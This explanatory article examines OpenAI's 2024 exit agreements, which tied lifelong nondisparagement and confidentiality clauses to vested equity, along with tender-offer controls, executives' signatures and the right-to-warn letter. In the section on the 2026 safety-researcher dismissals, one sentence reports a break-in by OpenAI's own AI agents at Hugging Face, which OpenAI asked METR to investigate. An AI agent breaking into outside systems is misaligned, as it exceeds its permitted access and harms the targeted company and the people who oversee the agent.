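# Nondisparagement agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

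## Exit agreements, vested equity and the question of avoided knowledge

A nondisparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company, even truthfully. Employers in many industries ask departing staff to sign one. Until May 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so on unusual terms. The promise had no end date, and the company told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign. Press reports that month led OpenAI to drop the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about the dangers of AI. A few weeks later, Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, gave up the nondisparagement clauses in its own severance agreements.

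Contracts like these drew attention outside employment law because of what their signers might know. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies held a good deal of non-public information about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, and that they had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. If they were right, outsiders lost more when a departing safety researcher stayed silent than when a departing salesperson did.

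### The promises in an exit agreement

Press accounts often call the whole bundle of exit terms an "NDA", which runs together promises that do different things.

A nondisparagement clause prohibits criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. A former engineer would break it by telling a reporter that her old employer rushed its safety tests. Under a nondisclosure clause, she promises to keep certain information confidential, and she could break it even by praising an unreleased product in too much detail. The confidential information can include the agreement itself, in which case she can't explain why she has gone quiet. Either promise can be called a "gag clause" to emphasize that it limits speech. Most of these promises bind only the employee, but in a mutual agreement the company also promises not to disparage her.

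In a general release, a person gives up legal claims against a company, for instance over unpaid wages or discrimination. OpenAI's exit papers consisted of a separation letter and a general release, and the release also contained the gag clauses. According to a commenter in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the only earlier warning was a line in the employment contract under which staff who refused to sign a general release on leaving would forfeit even their vested units. A new employee reading that line would probably have expected to sign away lawsuits, but she would have had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism, since a general release does not on its face concern speech.

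An ordinary severance agreement is a trade. Suppose an engineer loses her job and her employer offers three months' pay, $50,000, if she signs a release giving up her legal claims and a nondisparagement clause limiting her freedom to criticize the company. American employers mostly have no legal duty to offer severance, and she can refuse it and still keep her last paycheck and any shares she has already earned. Lawyers call the new money consideration, meaning something of value given in return for a promise. Courts generally won't enforce a promise without it.

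OpenAI's arrangement differed from this in what happened to employees who refused. Under the terms the news site Vox reported, an employee who declined to sign could end up poorer than she had been the day before she left. The forum commenter thought this made the agreement unenforceable, with some caveats, because an employer can't normally add new terms without giving something new in return. The comment is weak support for a legal conclusion, since the commenter had not seen the contracts or researched California law, and admitted that California law might invalidate the analysis. But it correctly identifies what was unusual about the agreement. A company normally pays a departing employee for her silence, rather than threatening to take away something she already has.

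### Equity already earned

Startup equity usually vests on a schedule, meaning that each portion becomes the employee's own after she has worked a certain time. A common schedule lasts four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months. An employee granted 4,000 shares on those terms owns none of them after eleven months, 1,000 after a year and 2,500 after two and a half years. If she leaves at that point, the remaining 1,500 go back to the company, but the 2,500 vested shares ordinarily stay hers, whatever her opinion of the company.

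People in the industry think of those 2,500 shares as wages. Business Insider explains that equity often makes up most of a tech worker's compensation, and that staff accept relatively low starting salaries in exchange for it. The worker has earned the shares by the time they vest, so taking them back, known as a clawback, resembles an employer asking for the return of last year's salary. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

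Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted that nondisclosure agreements were standard at many tech companies, but IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he’s embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) called the tie to vested equity unusual even by Silicon Valley standards. These judgments come from reporters and one lawyer, none of whom had counted contracts, but they are consistent with one another.

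In 2024, OpenAI's staff held "profit participation units" instead of ordinary shares. Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn’t selling equity, it’s selling shares of profits* explains that these units entitled the holder to a share of the future profits of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. Staff held them through Aestas, a company that OpenAI had set up to manage the offerings. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports former employees saying that with every grant they had to send the US tax authority a document putting the units' fair market value at $0. This valuation can make sense for tax purposes, because a claim on growth that hasn't happened yet can be worth nothing on the day of the grant. It became alarming when combined with a term in an Aestas document that let the company buy out a former employee at "Fair Market Value" whenever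 it chose. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

OpenAI announced a restructuring on 28 October 2025. Since then, all equity holders have owned the same kind of traditional stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* includes employees among those equity holders.

### Why a unit is worth little without a tender offer

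Staff could not sell vested OpenAI units on a stock market, as they could shares in a listed company. In mid-2024 OpenAI had no listing in prospect and was too expensive for another company to buy, so, as CNBC explained, staff could cash out in the near term only by selling to a private buyer. The sums were large on paper. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that a February 2024 deal letting employees sell their stakes had valued the company at $86 billion.

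A tender offer is an organised version of such a sale. The company finds a buyer or buys the shares itself, and decides who may sell and how much. Holders then have a short time to accept the price. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes one that OpenAI arranged with the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024. SoftBank would buy up to $1.6 billion of shares at $210 each. About 400 current and former employees qualified, all of whom had received their equity more than two years earlier. Each could offer up to $10 million of vested stock and had until 24 December to decide.

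The company therefore has power over equity that it no longer owns. OpenAI had held three tender rounds by June 2024, in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and from November 2023 to March 2024. Former staff typically sold months after current staff, and in at least two of the rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff. Former staff who had gone to competitors sold outside the tender, in direct transactions with OpenAI or buyers it had approved. OpenAI said the law obliged it to share certain information with every buyer and seller in the same offer, and that earlier offers had disclosed detailed financial data and unannounced dealings with Microsoft. That is a reasonable ground for excluding competitors' employees from the tenders, but it doesn't explain the lower cap for other former staff.

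The exit papers also said that a departing employee who didn't sign would be ineligible for future tender offers. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had in the past received the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed. That assurance is hard to assess because it covered only "eligible" employees. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was taking a tough approach, but a common one, since private companies generally keep wide discretion over the resale of their equity.

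An employee who refused to sign had reason to fear that OpenAI might cancel her units, or that it might let her keep them but never let her sell them. A promise not to claw back units addresses only the first risk.

OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would take part equally in its annual tender offers. The SoftBank sale that December was looser than its predecessors but not quite equal. If holders offered more than SoftBank wanted, current employees could sell their full $10 million, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million. Sales have since grown much larger. In October 2025, more than 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, close to $11 million each, according to *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. 李's *IPO前再套现*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that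 a further sale of about $7 billion in August 2026 valued the company at $852 billion. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that June, without announcing a date. Once a company lists, its staff can eventually sell on the open market, so its power to exclude someone from a tender offer matters much less.

### Timeline

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned the week the story broke. Both had at first said very little about their reasons for leaving, and Vox's reporting offered one possible explanation for why they said so little.

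- 17 May 2024: Vox reports that OpenAI's exit papers impose a lifelong ban on criticism, on pain of losing vested equity, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes on his blog the same day.
- 18 May 2024: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologises on X and writes that the company has never clawed back anyone's vested equity, a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces.
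- 22 May 2024: Vox publishes a second report based on leaked company documents, and Altman and other executives answer questions about the contracts at a weekly staff meeting.
- 23 May 2024: OpenAI tells former staff that it will not cancel vested units and releases most of them from their nondisparagement clauses, with an exception for mutual agreements.
- 4 June 2024: Seven named and six anonymous employees and former employees of AI companies publish the right-to-warn letter.
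- Early July 2024: Anthropic acknowledges nondisparagement clauses in its past severance agreements and gives them up.
- About 1 October 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, which The Wall Street Journal first reports on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

The 2026 dismissals belong on the list for a different reason from the rest, because the public dispute over them is about confidential information and neither side has presented it as being about nondisparagement. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI statement on 9 October described a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. One of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, wrote that OpenAI had told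 him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs allowed, and say that colleagues who remain are now afraid to speak. OpenAI has not published the details of its investigation, so the public can't tell whose account of the conduct is right. The fear they describe doesn't depend on whose account is right, because staff who are unsure what they're allowed to say may avoid saying even what is permitted, with or without a gag clause.

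### Who might not find out

Silencing former staff could be a way of avoiding knowledge, a way of hiding it, or neither. Which description fits may well depend on who stays ignorant. People avoid knowledge when they suspect something and arrange not to find out, which the law sometimes treats as equivalent to knowing, under the name of willful blindness. Hiding knowledge means keeping what one already knows from somebody else. "Neither" is also a serious possibility, since a company may want silence because it is raising money and dislikes bad press, or because a lawyer pasted in a clause from the last contract and nobody looked at it again.

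Of the groups considered here, only executives could have used these contracts to avoid knowledge, since the contracts were theirs. They also had the best chance to learn what a departing employee knew, because she worked for them and the nondisparagement clause took effect only when she left. The clause could therefore keep them ignorant only indirectly. Employees who expected to sign it might become cautious before they left, or it might keep out of the press a problem that executives would face only after reading about it in a newspaper.

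The board of directors supervises the executives but gets much of its information from them. A former employee with a complaint is one of the few sources that management doesn't filter. At OpenAI the two groups overlap, because Altman sits on the board he answers to. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to bodies including the company's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the business.

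Regulators depend on what companies tell them and on people who come forward. Hilton and colleagues argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were a poor fit because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. A former employee might therefore be unsure whether she could safely describe such a risk to an official.

The public is the widest audience, including journalists, customers and people considering a job at the company. It had no part in drafting the contracts, so it was not responsible for any ignorance they caused. The signatories also wanted a route to independent organisations with relevant expertise. These fall between regulators and the public, because they can understand technical warnings that a newspaper reader could not but have no power to compel an answer. METR is one such organisation, and OpenAI had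 itself asked for its scrutiny.

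## What OpenAI's exit papers said

The wording of two sets of documents determined how much a former employee could safely tell any of these people. The agreement governing Aestas, the company through which staff held their equity, set the conditions for keeping and selling it. Employees received the exit papers later, when they resigned, and had seven days to sign them.

### The Aestas agreement

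OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* is dated 10 April 2023. The public copy contains only the cover, the part on transfers and withdrawals, and the signature page, so it omits, for example, the definition of "Cause" and the rules in section 6.9 on using and disclosing information. Employees held units in Aestas Management Company, which had an interest in Aestas, but the withdrawal rules applied to them as if they held their interest in Aestas directly. OpenAI GP, which managed Aestas, signed for both itself and the members.

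On the day she left, an employee stopped being a member and became an "assignee", who keeps the economic rights in an interest and very little else. She would still receive her share of any distributions, but she couldn't vote or see the books. If she suspected that Aestas had underpaid her, she could hire an independent accounting firm to review its accounts, at her own expense and at most once a year. The firm could tell her only whether she had received everything she was owed.

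Section 7.5(c) contains the threat to vested equity. A departing member had 60 days to sign and deliver a general release of claims against Aestas and its other members, covering matters up to the day she left. If she missed the deadline, her units were reduced to zero, retroactive to her departure, and she had to return any distributions she would not have received without them. The wording, "shall be cancelled", is mandatory. OpenAI maintained that it never cancelled anyone's vested units. If so, it was not applying its own agreement, but a departing employee who read section 7.5(c) had no way of knowing that.

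Section 7.3(b) also let OpenAI force a member out on any of six grounds. These included no longer working for the company, disclosing information in breach of section 6.9, and a good-faith judgment by the company that her continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests or those of its affiliates. Section 7.5(d) let the company cancel her vested units at its "sole and absolute discretion", but only if it had removed her on certain of these grounds. The "materially adverse" ground and "Cause" qualified, as did some technical defects in how she came to hold her stake or how many people shared in it. No longer working at OpenAI was not enough by itself.

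Vox's second report described this as a power to wipe out the vested equity of any employee the company terminated, which is broader than the actual text. A critic might still have feared the power, because OpenAI would decide what counted as harm to OpenAI. Oddly, leaking information is a ground for removing a member but not for cancelling their units, although the company could presumably have called a serious leak materially adverse and cancelled the units on that basis. It is unclear how far the power extended to people who had already left, because they would no longer have been members who could be removed.

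Section 7.8(g) let OpenAI buy out any assignee at any time, without any fault on her part, for the "Fair Market Value" of her interest. Anyone who left the company became an assignee. This term alarmed staff who had reported their units to the tax authority as worth $0. The public pages don't include the definition of fair market value, so it is unclear how realistic their fear was. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that the company told equity holders that June that it would not enforce any forced redemption at fair market value and would revise its documents.

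Under section 7.9, the manager of Aestas decided how many vested units people could sell in a tender offer, when and at what price, and which holders and buyers could take part. OpenAI set no standard for choosing among holders and gave those it excluded no right to an explanation. Excluded holders also could not sell to a buyer of their own without the company's consent, which section 7.2(a) required for any transfer. The manager needed no grounds to leave someone out of a sale, although cancelling units required at least a missed deadline or a ground for removal.

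### The separation letter and the general release

The separation letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned mostly covers final pay, laptops and health insurance. One sentence sets a condition for keeping vested units: "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 ...". The letter cites the agreements under which the employee received her units as the source of this requirement, though the term matches section 7.5(c). It also classifies her as a "Withdrawn Member" of Aestas from her last day, which starts the 60-day period and makes her an assignee. The letter does not mention disparagement or secrecy.

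Those come in the attached general release, which has 25 numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, all the employee gets in return is to keep the units that have already vested. Paragraph 2 rules out any further payment, so she receives none of the new money an ordinary severance agreement provides.

Paragraph 6 contains the main release, in which the employee gives up claims against OpenAI arising from conduct up to the date of the agreement, including claims for discrimination, harassment, fraud, retaliation and whistleblowing. For example, if the company moved an engineer off a project because she reported a failed safety test, and she later resigned and signed the agreement, she would give up her right to sue over the transfer. Under paragraph 7, she would also give up claims she didn't yet know she had. She would keep a few claims that the law doesn't let anyone waive, such as those for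 workers' compensation and unemployment benefits.

In paragraph 5, she promises not to sue, but she may still file charges with state and federal agencies, give them information and take part in investigations. She also agrees not to take any money an agency wins on her behalf. OpenAI worded the exception around claims, hearings and investigations, so it clearly covers an engineer who answers questions in an existing federal inquiry, but less clearly covers one who wants to volunteer a concern about a model's dangers when nobody is investigating. No comparable exception covers approaches to foreign regulators, journalists or independent testers such as METR.

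Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the terms and the settlement amount confidential "now and forever". She may tell only her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, and she is liable if any of them repeats the information. Paragraph 12 bars her from disclosing protected information she learned at work without the chief operating officer's written consent. The examples include trade secrets, policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". An account of how OpenAI decided that a model was safe to release would probably be covered, whatever its tone.

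Piper (2024) broke the story in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, writing that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Paragraph 10 doesn't go quite that far. An ex-employee who said only that she had signed something when she left would have had a good argument that she had revealed neither the terms nor the amount. The difference is small in practice, because if she told a reporter she couldn't comment because she had promised not to criticize OpenAI, she would be disclosing a term.

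In paragraph 14, the nondisparagement clause, the employee agrees not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no exception for true statements and no end date, so Piper was right to describe the ban as lasting for the rest of a person's life. It also protects OpenAI's officers, directors, affiliates and equity holders, so a harsh remark about one of its investors could be a breach. OpenAI makes no promise about how it will speak of the employee. The same paragraph forbids interfering with the company's relationships with prospective employees, so even advising a friend against taking a job there might have been risky.

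Paragraph 14 has two exceptions. One preserves rights that workers can't waive, including the right under federal labor law to act together over their working conditions. The other lets an employee comply with laws and official orders, though she must promptly notify OpenAI's human resources department of any such order.

The phrase about harming OpenAI's reputation also narrows the clause, though press summaries tended to drop it. Gizmodo, for example, wrote only that speaking negatively about the company could jeopardize a former employee's equity. An engineer who published a dry table of failed test results might argue that she was trying to inform other researchers. That would be much harder to argue if she told a newspaper that executives had ignored the results. The qualifier might have helped her win a dispute, but speaking would still have been risky because she couldn't know beforehand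 where an arbitrator would draw the line. Courts often read an unclear term against whoever drafted it, but in paragraph 22 the employee agrees that this contract won't be read that way.

Speaking remained unsafe mainly because paragraph 11 ties these promises to the equity. If OpenAI proves a breach, ordinarily before a private arbitrator in San Francisco, it can recover whatever the employee received under the agreement, including her units. The amount doesn't depend on how much harm the remark did. The loser also pays the winner's legal fees. Piper's report that an employee could lose all her vested equity for a violation is therefore accurate.

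Paragraph 24 makes the release void if the employee doesn't sign it within seven days. Vox wrote that employees had a week to accept the terms or risk forfeiting what could be millions. Only the offer lapsed after a week, and the employee wouldn't lose the units until the sixtieth day. But an employee who missed the first deadline needed OpenAI to send the form again, and nothing in the papers required it to.

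Parts of the release look like a reused form. Paragraphs 4 and 8 are blank, and paragraph 11 refers to noncompetition obligations "set forth in this Agreement", but no paragraph spells any out. This somewhat supports the idea that nobody thought hard about the gag clauses. Reuse is a weaker explanation for the link to equity. The passages on payment and recovery name equity interests in OpenAI and its affiliates, so someone had evidently adapted them for the company.

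### From a release of claims to a promise of silence

Under Section 7.5(c), a departing employee had to sign a general release of claims, which ordinarily means a waiver of lawsuits. But the release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI used that phrase to add gag clauses. It supplied a form that combined the waiver with promises of secrecy and nondisparagement, and treated the whole form as the required release. OpenAI acknowledged this in a May 2024 memo, which CNBC quoted as telling former staff that they might have heard they had to sign a release with a nondisparagement provision to keep their vested units.

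The form also went beyond section 7.5(c) in smaller ways. The Aestas agreement called for a release of claims against Aestas and its members over Aestas's affairs, but paragraph 6 of the form released claims against OpenAI and its officers over anything to do with the job. The agreement also barred the company from requiring an employee to give up rights over events after her departure. Paragraph 6 covered claims up to the date of the release, which could be several days after she left. On its face, it required an employee who signed on the sixth day to give up any claim over how OpenAI had pressed her to sign during the previous five.

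This suggests that an employee could have ignored OpenAI's form, had her own lawyer write a plain release of claims, and delivered it within the 60 days. She would have waived her legal claims, as the agreement required, and kept both her units and her freedom to criticize the company. One argument for this reading is that if "acceptable" had no limits, OpenAI could have demanded almost anything in exchange for equity she had already earned. Section 7.5(c) also lists three rights that the release may not diminish: indemnification, distributions that the company failed to pay through gross negligence or willful misconduct, and rights over later events. A waiver of claims might otherwise remove these kinds of rights, so the drafters probably had such a waiver in mind.

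OpenAI could, however, have called her release unacceptable. It had also written in the separation letter that it would provide the document, which suggests it didn't expect a substitute. Other parts of the Aestas agreement can support either side. Papers for transferring an interest need only be "reasonably satisfactory" to the company, so the absence of "reasonably" from section 7.5(c) suggests the company had more discretion there. But where OpenAI wanted unlimited discretion it wrote "sole and absolute discretion", and section 7.5(c) doesn't use that phrase. The employee had a respectable argument, whether or not the gag clauses were lawful, but she would have had to risk her equity to rely on it.

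### Emails, deadlines and a second threat

Most people had little time to understand the papers. Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee, who had asked for two more weeks, received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Neither reply, as Vox quoted it, mentioned the 60 days in OpenAI's own letter. Most former employees gave in and signed, which also meant confirming in paragraph 9 that they were acting without duress and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

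When one departing employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI sent him new papers with a different threat. Vox published three versions of the departure documents and described the penalty as the most important difference between them. The letter with the 60-day deadline made keeping the units depend on signing, while the later papers threatened exclusion from tender offers.

The Aestas agreement gave firmer support to the new threat of exclusion from sales than to the older threat of cancelling units. Section 7.9 let the manager choose who could sell, whereas cancelling units under section 7.5(c) was open to dispute over what counted as a release. The company did not clearly give up the older threat, since the later papers listed exclusion from sales as one consequence "among other things".

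Signing didn't guarantee a place in tender events either. CNBC reported that participants also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". In late May, a former employee wrote to ask the company whether it would ever exclude anyone from tender events, and if so, under what circumstances. He had received no reply when CNBC published its story on 11 June.

OpenAI's public answers became broader over those weeks. In May it told Vox that former employees had been able to sell their shares at the same price "regardless of where they work", which left open whether they had to sign the exit papers. By 10 June it was telling CNBC that it did not matter what they had signed either. Later that month it opened its tender offers to former staff who had joined competitors, CNBC reported. At the time of the December 2024 sale, Fortune (2024) noted that three senior figures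 at Anthropic might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they owned.

In August 2025, Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that former staff were also among the sellers in a planned sale of about $6 billion. So OpenAI used its discretion more generously after 2024, but it kept control. In a July 2025 notice, OpenAI (2025) warned that any transfer of its equity without its written consent was void.

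### A $2 million example

In a hypothetical case under the terms OpenAI later dropped, an engineer leaves on 1 March 2024 with vested units worth $2 million at the last tender price, and receives the exit papers that day. The release is void after 8 March. If OpenAI has not received an acceptable release from her by the end of 30 April, section 7.5(c) cancels her units as of 1 March.

If she signs on 6 March, she keeps the $2 million in units, but OpenAI still decides when she can sell them and can still redeem them at fair market value. It let former staff sell up to $2 million each in at least two earlier rounds, so she might be able to sell everything at the next opportunity. If she gives a critical interview three years later, OpenAI can try to recover the full $2 million plus its legal fees. Even if she put the chance of that at 5%, the expected loss would be $100,000, a high price for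 one interview. Selling the units first might not protect her, because paragraph 11 also covers payments made under the agreement.

If she refuses, the offer will have expired by 9 March, but she will still have her units. Under the agreement, she loses them after 30 April, 53 days after the offer's deadline. She is free to criticize OpenAI, though the confidentiality agreement she signed on joining still applies. The cost of refusing depends on whether the company cancels her units as its agreement provides. If she thinks the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is $200,000, and at one in two it is $1 million. She has little to base an estimate on, since former colleagues who signed can't discuss the terms with her.

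OpenAI might instead let her keep her units but exclude her from sales, as the later papers threatened. She would formally have lost nothing, and she could speak. She would share in any distributions, but the Aestas agreement warns on its cover that the company may never make a profit. She couldn't put the $2 million toward a house unless OpenAI let her sell. Every new tender offer would remind her what she gave up by refusing to sign. If OpenAI were willing to let her sign late, each offer would also give her another reason to do so.

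She could also offer a plain release of her own. If she delivers it on 4 March and OpenAI accepts, she keeps both the units and her freedom to criticize. If OpenAI rejects it by 8 March, she can still sign the official form. But if she needs until 20 March to find a lawyer and get the release written, the official form will have lapsed. If OpenAI then rejects her release, she has to hope that it will reissue the form or that a court or arbitrator will find her version good enough. OpenAI could also say nothing until May. The seven-day limit therefore most weakened this option, which was safest for someone who had a lawyer ready before she resigned.

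## What OpenAI's leaders said and what they had signed

The engineer with $2 million in units had to guess whether OpenAI would cancel them. Between 17 and 23 May 2024, the company promised not to. Its executives also tried to explain how the threat had got into the documents, but this was harder because they had signed them.

### The statements of 17 to 23 May

OpenAI did not reply in time for Piper's first story, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. After the story appeared on 17 May, a spokesperson sent her a statement saying that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign a release or a nondisparagement agreement. Nothing in the papers contradicts the first claim, but the second conflicts with both the separation letter and the mandatory wording of the Aestas agreement.

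Piper's sources close to the company took the statement as a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The spokesperson didn't clarify whether OpenAI had been ready to cancel units until very recently or had been threatening people with a penalty it never meant to impose.

Altman went further in a post the next day, admitting that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He called it a real embarrassment and took the blame: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", a welcome promise that did not accurately describe the contract. He said the provision was in "previous" exit papers, although by his own account the company was still changing the language.

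In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote that "The team did catch this ~month ago." He blamed himself for how long it had taken. So people had been leaving under these terms for about five years, and someone at OpenAI had seen a problem before any reporter published it. At least one set of exit papers with gag clauses was dated 29 April 2024. Depending on how loosely Kwon meant "month", OpenAI may have kept using the terms for a week or more after the team noticed the problem.

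It isn't clear what the team caught. Kwon may have meant that the team had realised the condition was a problem. The condition was stated plainly in a letter he had signed, so the team can hardly have just discovered that it existed, unless he had never read the letter.

On 22 May, Vox published Piper's second story, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*. She had asked OpenAI whether the clauses had been added to the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. The company didn't answer directly, but Kwon sent a statement apologising for the distress caused to "great people who have worked hard for us". That evening the company apologised more fully for the terms, saying it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", but it did not explain who had known about them.

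OpenAI put the promise in writing to each former employee in a memo of 23 May. Bloomberg quoted the memo as stating that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. OpenAI told former staff only that they "may have been informed" of the condition, though it could have checked its own letters to find out.

### Who signed which document

| Document | Signed by | What it did to vested units | What it did to criticism |
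| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Sam Altman, three times | Cancelled them if no acceptable release arrived within 60 days | Nothing in the published pages |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Made signing a release the condition for keeping them | Nothing |
| General release | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Offered them as the only return for signing, and let OpenAI recover them after a breach | Banned it for life |

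Piper wrote that she had scrolled to the end of the Aestas agreement wondering who had set this up, and found three signatures, all Altman's. He was signing for both the manager and the members, so he probably signed all three at one sitting, which makes the number less damning than it sounds.

Altman signed the agreement that took units away from former employees who did not sign a release. The published signatures on the documents that required silence are other people's. Only the release contained both the equity terms and the ban on criticism, and Vox reported that Lightcap had signed it. In the statements that Vox and Bloomberg published that week, OpenAI did not explain what Lightcap had understood the release to do.

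Under contract law, a signature generally binds signers whether or not they have read the document. OpenAI would have relied on that rule against an engineer who signed the release in a hurry. The same rule made OpenAI responsible for the Aestas agreement, whatever Altman remembered of it. But a signature is weaker evidence of what the signer knew. It shows that he had the chance to read the text, and probably that a lawyer had prepared it for him. He may have read every line, a one-page summary, or only the signature line.

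### What Altman might have known

Altman may have known about the whole arrangement. The terms were unusual enough that a lawyer would have had reason to mention them to him. Piper found it hard to see how the executives could have signed such papers without realising what was going on. People also seemed to sign willingly, which should have made Altman wonder what they were getting in return, but only if he knew that nearly everyone who left was promising lifelong silence.

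He may instead have signed without reading. The 2019 date Kwon gave supports this a little. The April 2023 agreement was an amended and restated version, so it probably kept the cancellation rule from an earlier text, and a busy executive is more likely to ask what has changed than to reread the rest. It would also have been reckless to deny all knowledge in public if he remembered signing, because his signature could leak, as it did within four days. But the secrecy had lasted for years, and he might have expected it to continue.

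Another possibility is that Altman knew departing staff had to sign a release but didn't know what his staff had put in it. A careful reader of the Aestas agreement could take section 7.5(c) for an ordinary waiver of lawsuits. In that case, "this was happening" could refer to the use of the penalty to obtain silence. But Altman's post was about the penalty itself. He wrote that a provision on cancelling equity should never have been "in any documents or communication", and one of those documents had his name on it. If he had read that agreement, he had at some point known about the provision, and his post gave readers the wrong impression.

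This last explanation fits the documents slightly better than the others, but the documents don't rule out a deliberate lie. Drafts of the 2023 agreement, or emails between Altman and the lawyers who prepared it, might show which explanation is right. Vox asked OpenAI whether his statements contradicted the clauses in the documents he had signed, and OpenAI did not respond.

An innocent explanation is less plausible for Kwon. The sentence about units in the separation letter takes no legal training to understand. Unlike Altman, he didn't claim that he hadn't known about the provision, and his message to staff was closer to an admission that he should have dealt with it years earlier.

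In a company Slack message seen by CNBC, an employee who resigned in early June tagged Altman and wrote that after "fully hearing leadership's responses", his trust in the company's leaders was "completely broken". He asked how Altman expected people to trust him to develop artificial general intelligence safely when he had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening departing staff.

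### Sworn statements in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, made the most direct accusation. He wrote that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the exit agreements. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported on his three-page declaration, which accompanied a brief that the former employees wanted to file in Musk's case against OpenAI and Altman.

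Markov seems to have based his belief on the signatures Vox made public, not on private information. Futurism reports that Altman denied at an all-hands meeting that he had known of the clause, and that Vox published the signed documents soon afterwards. The Decoder quotes Markov as writing that "this course of events" had led him to his belief. Markov adds a witness's account that Altman made the denial to staff in person as well as on X. Futurism and The Decoder are both imprecise about what Altman signed. Futurism says he had signed off on the clause about criticism, whereas Vox reported his signature on the Aestas agreement.

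Markov worked for a competitor, which is a reason for caution. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, and the court never examined whether they were true. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused permission to file the brief because it contained factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions.

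When Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026, much of the testimony was about Altman's honesty in other matters. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. The Mendocino Voice reports that a lawyer cross-examining Altman listed Murati, Sutskever and two former board members as witnesses who had testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said, but did not agree.

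KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI and Altman, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. We can't tell from the verdict whether Altman was candid about the exit papers. The testimony makes it somewhat easier to believe that he would deny something he knew, but it is limited evidence because it concerned other events and three of the four witnesses had been on the board that removed him in 2023.

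An older episode is a closer parallel because it also involved a contract. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker investigation into how OpenAI negotiated a deal with Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from mergers. Altman denied that it existed until Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this. If Amodei's account is right, Altman could have been denying a term he knew about, or he could equally have failed to take in what the contract contained, which is roughly what he claimed about other contracts in May 2024.

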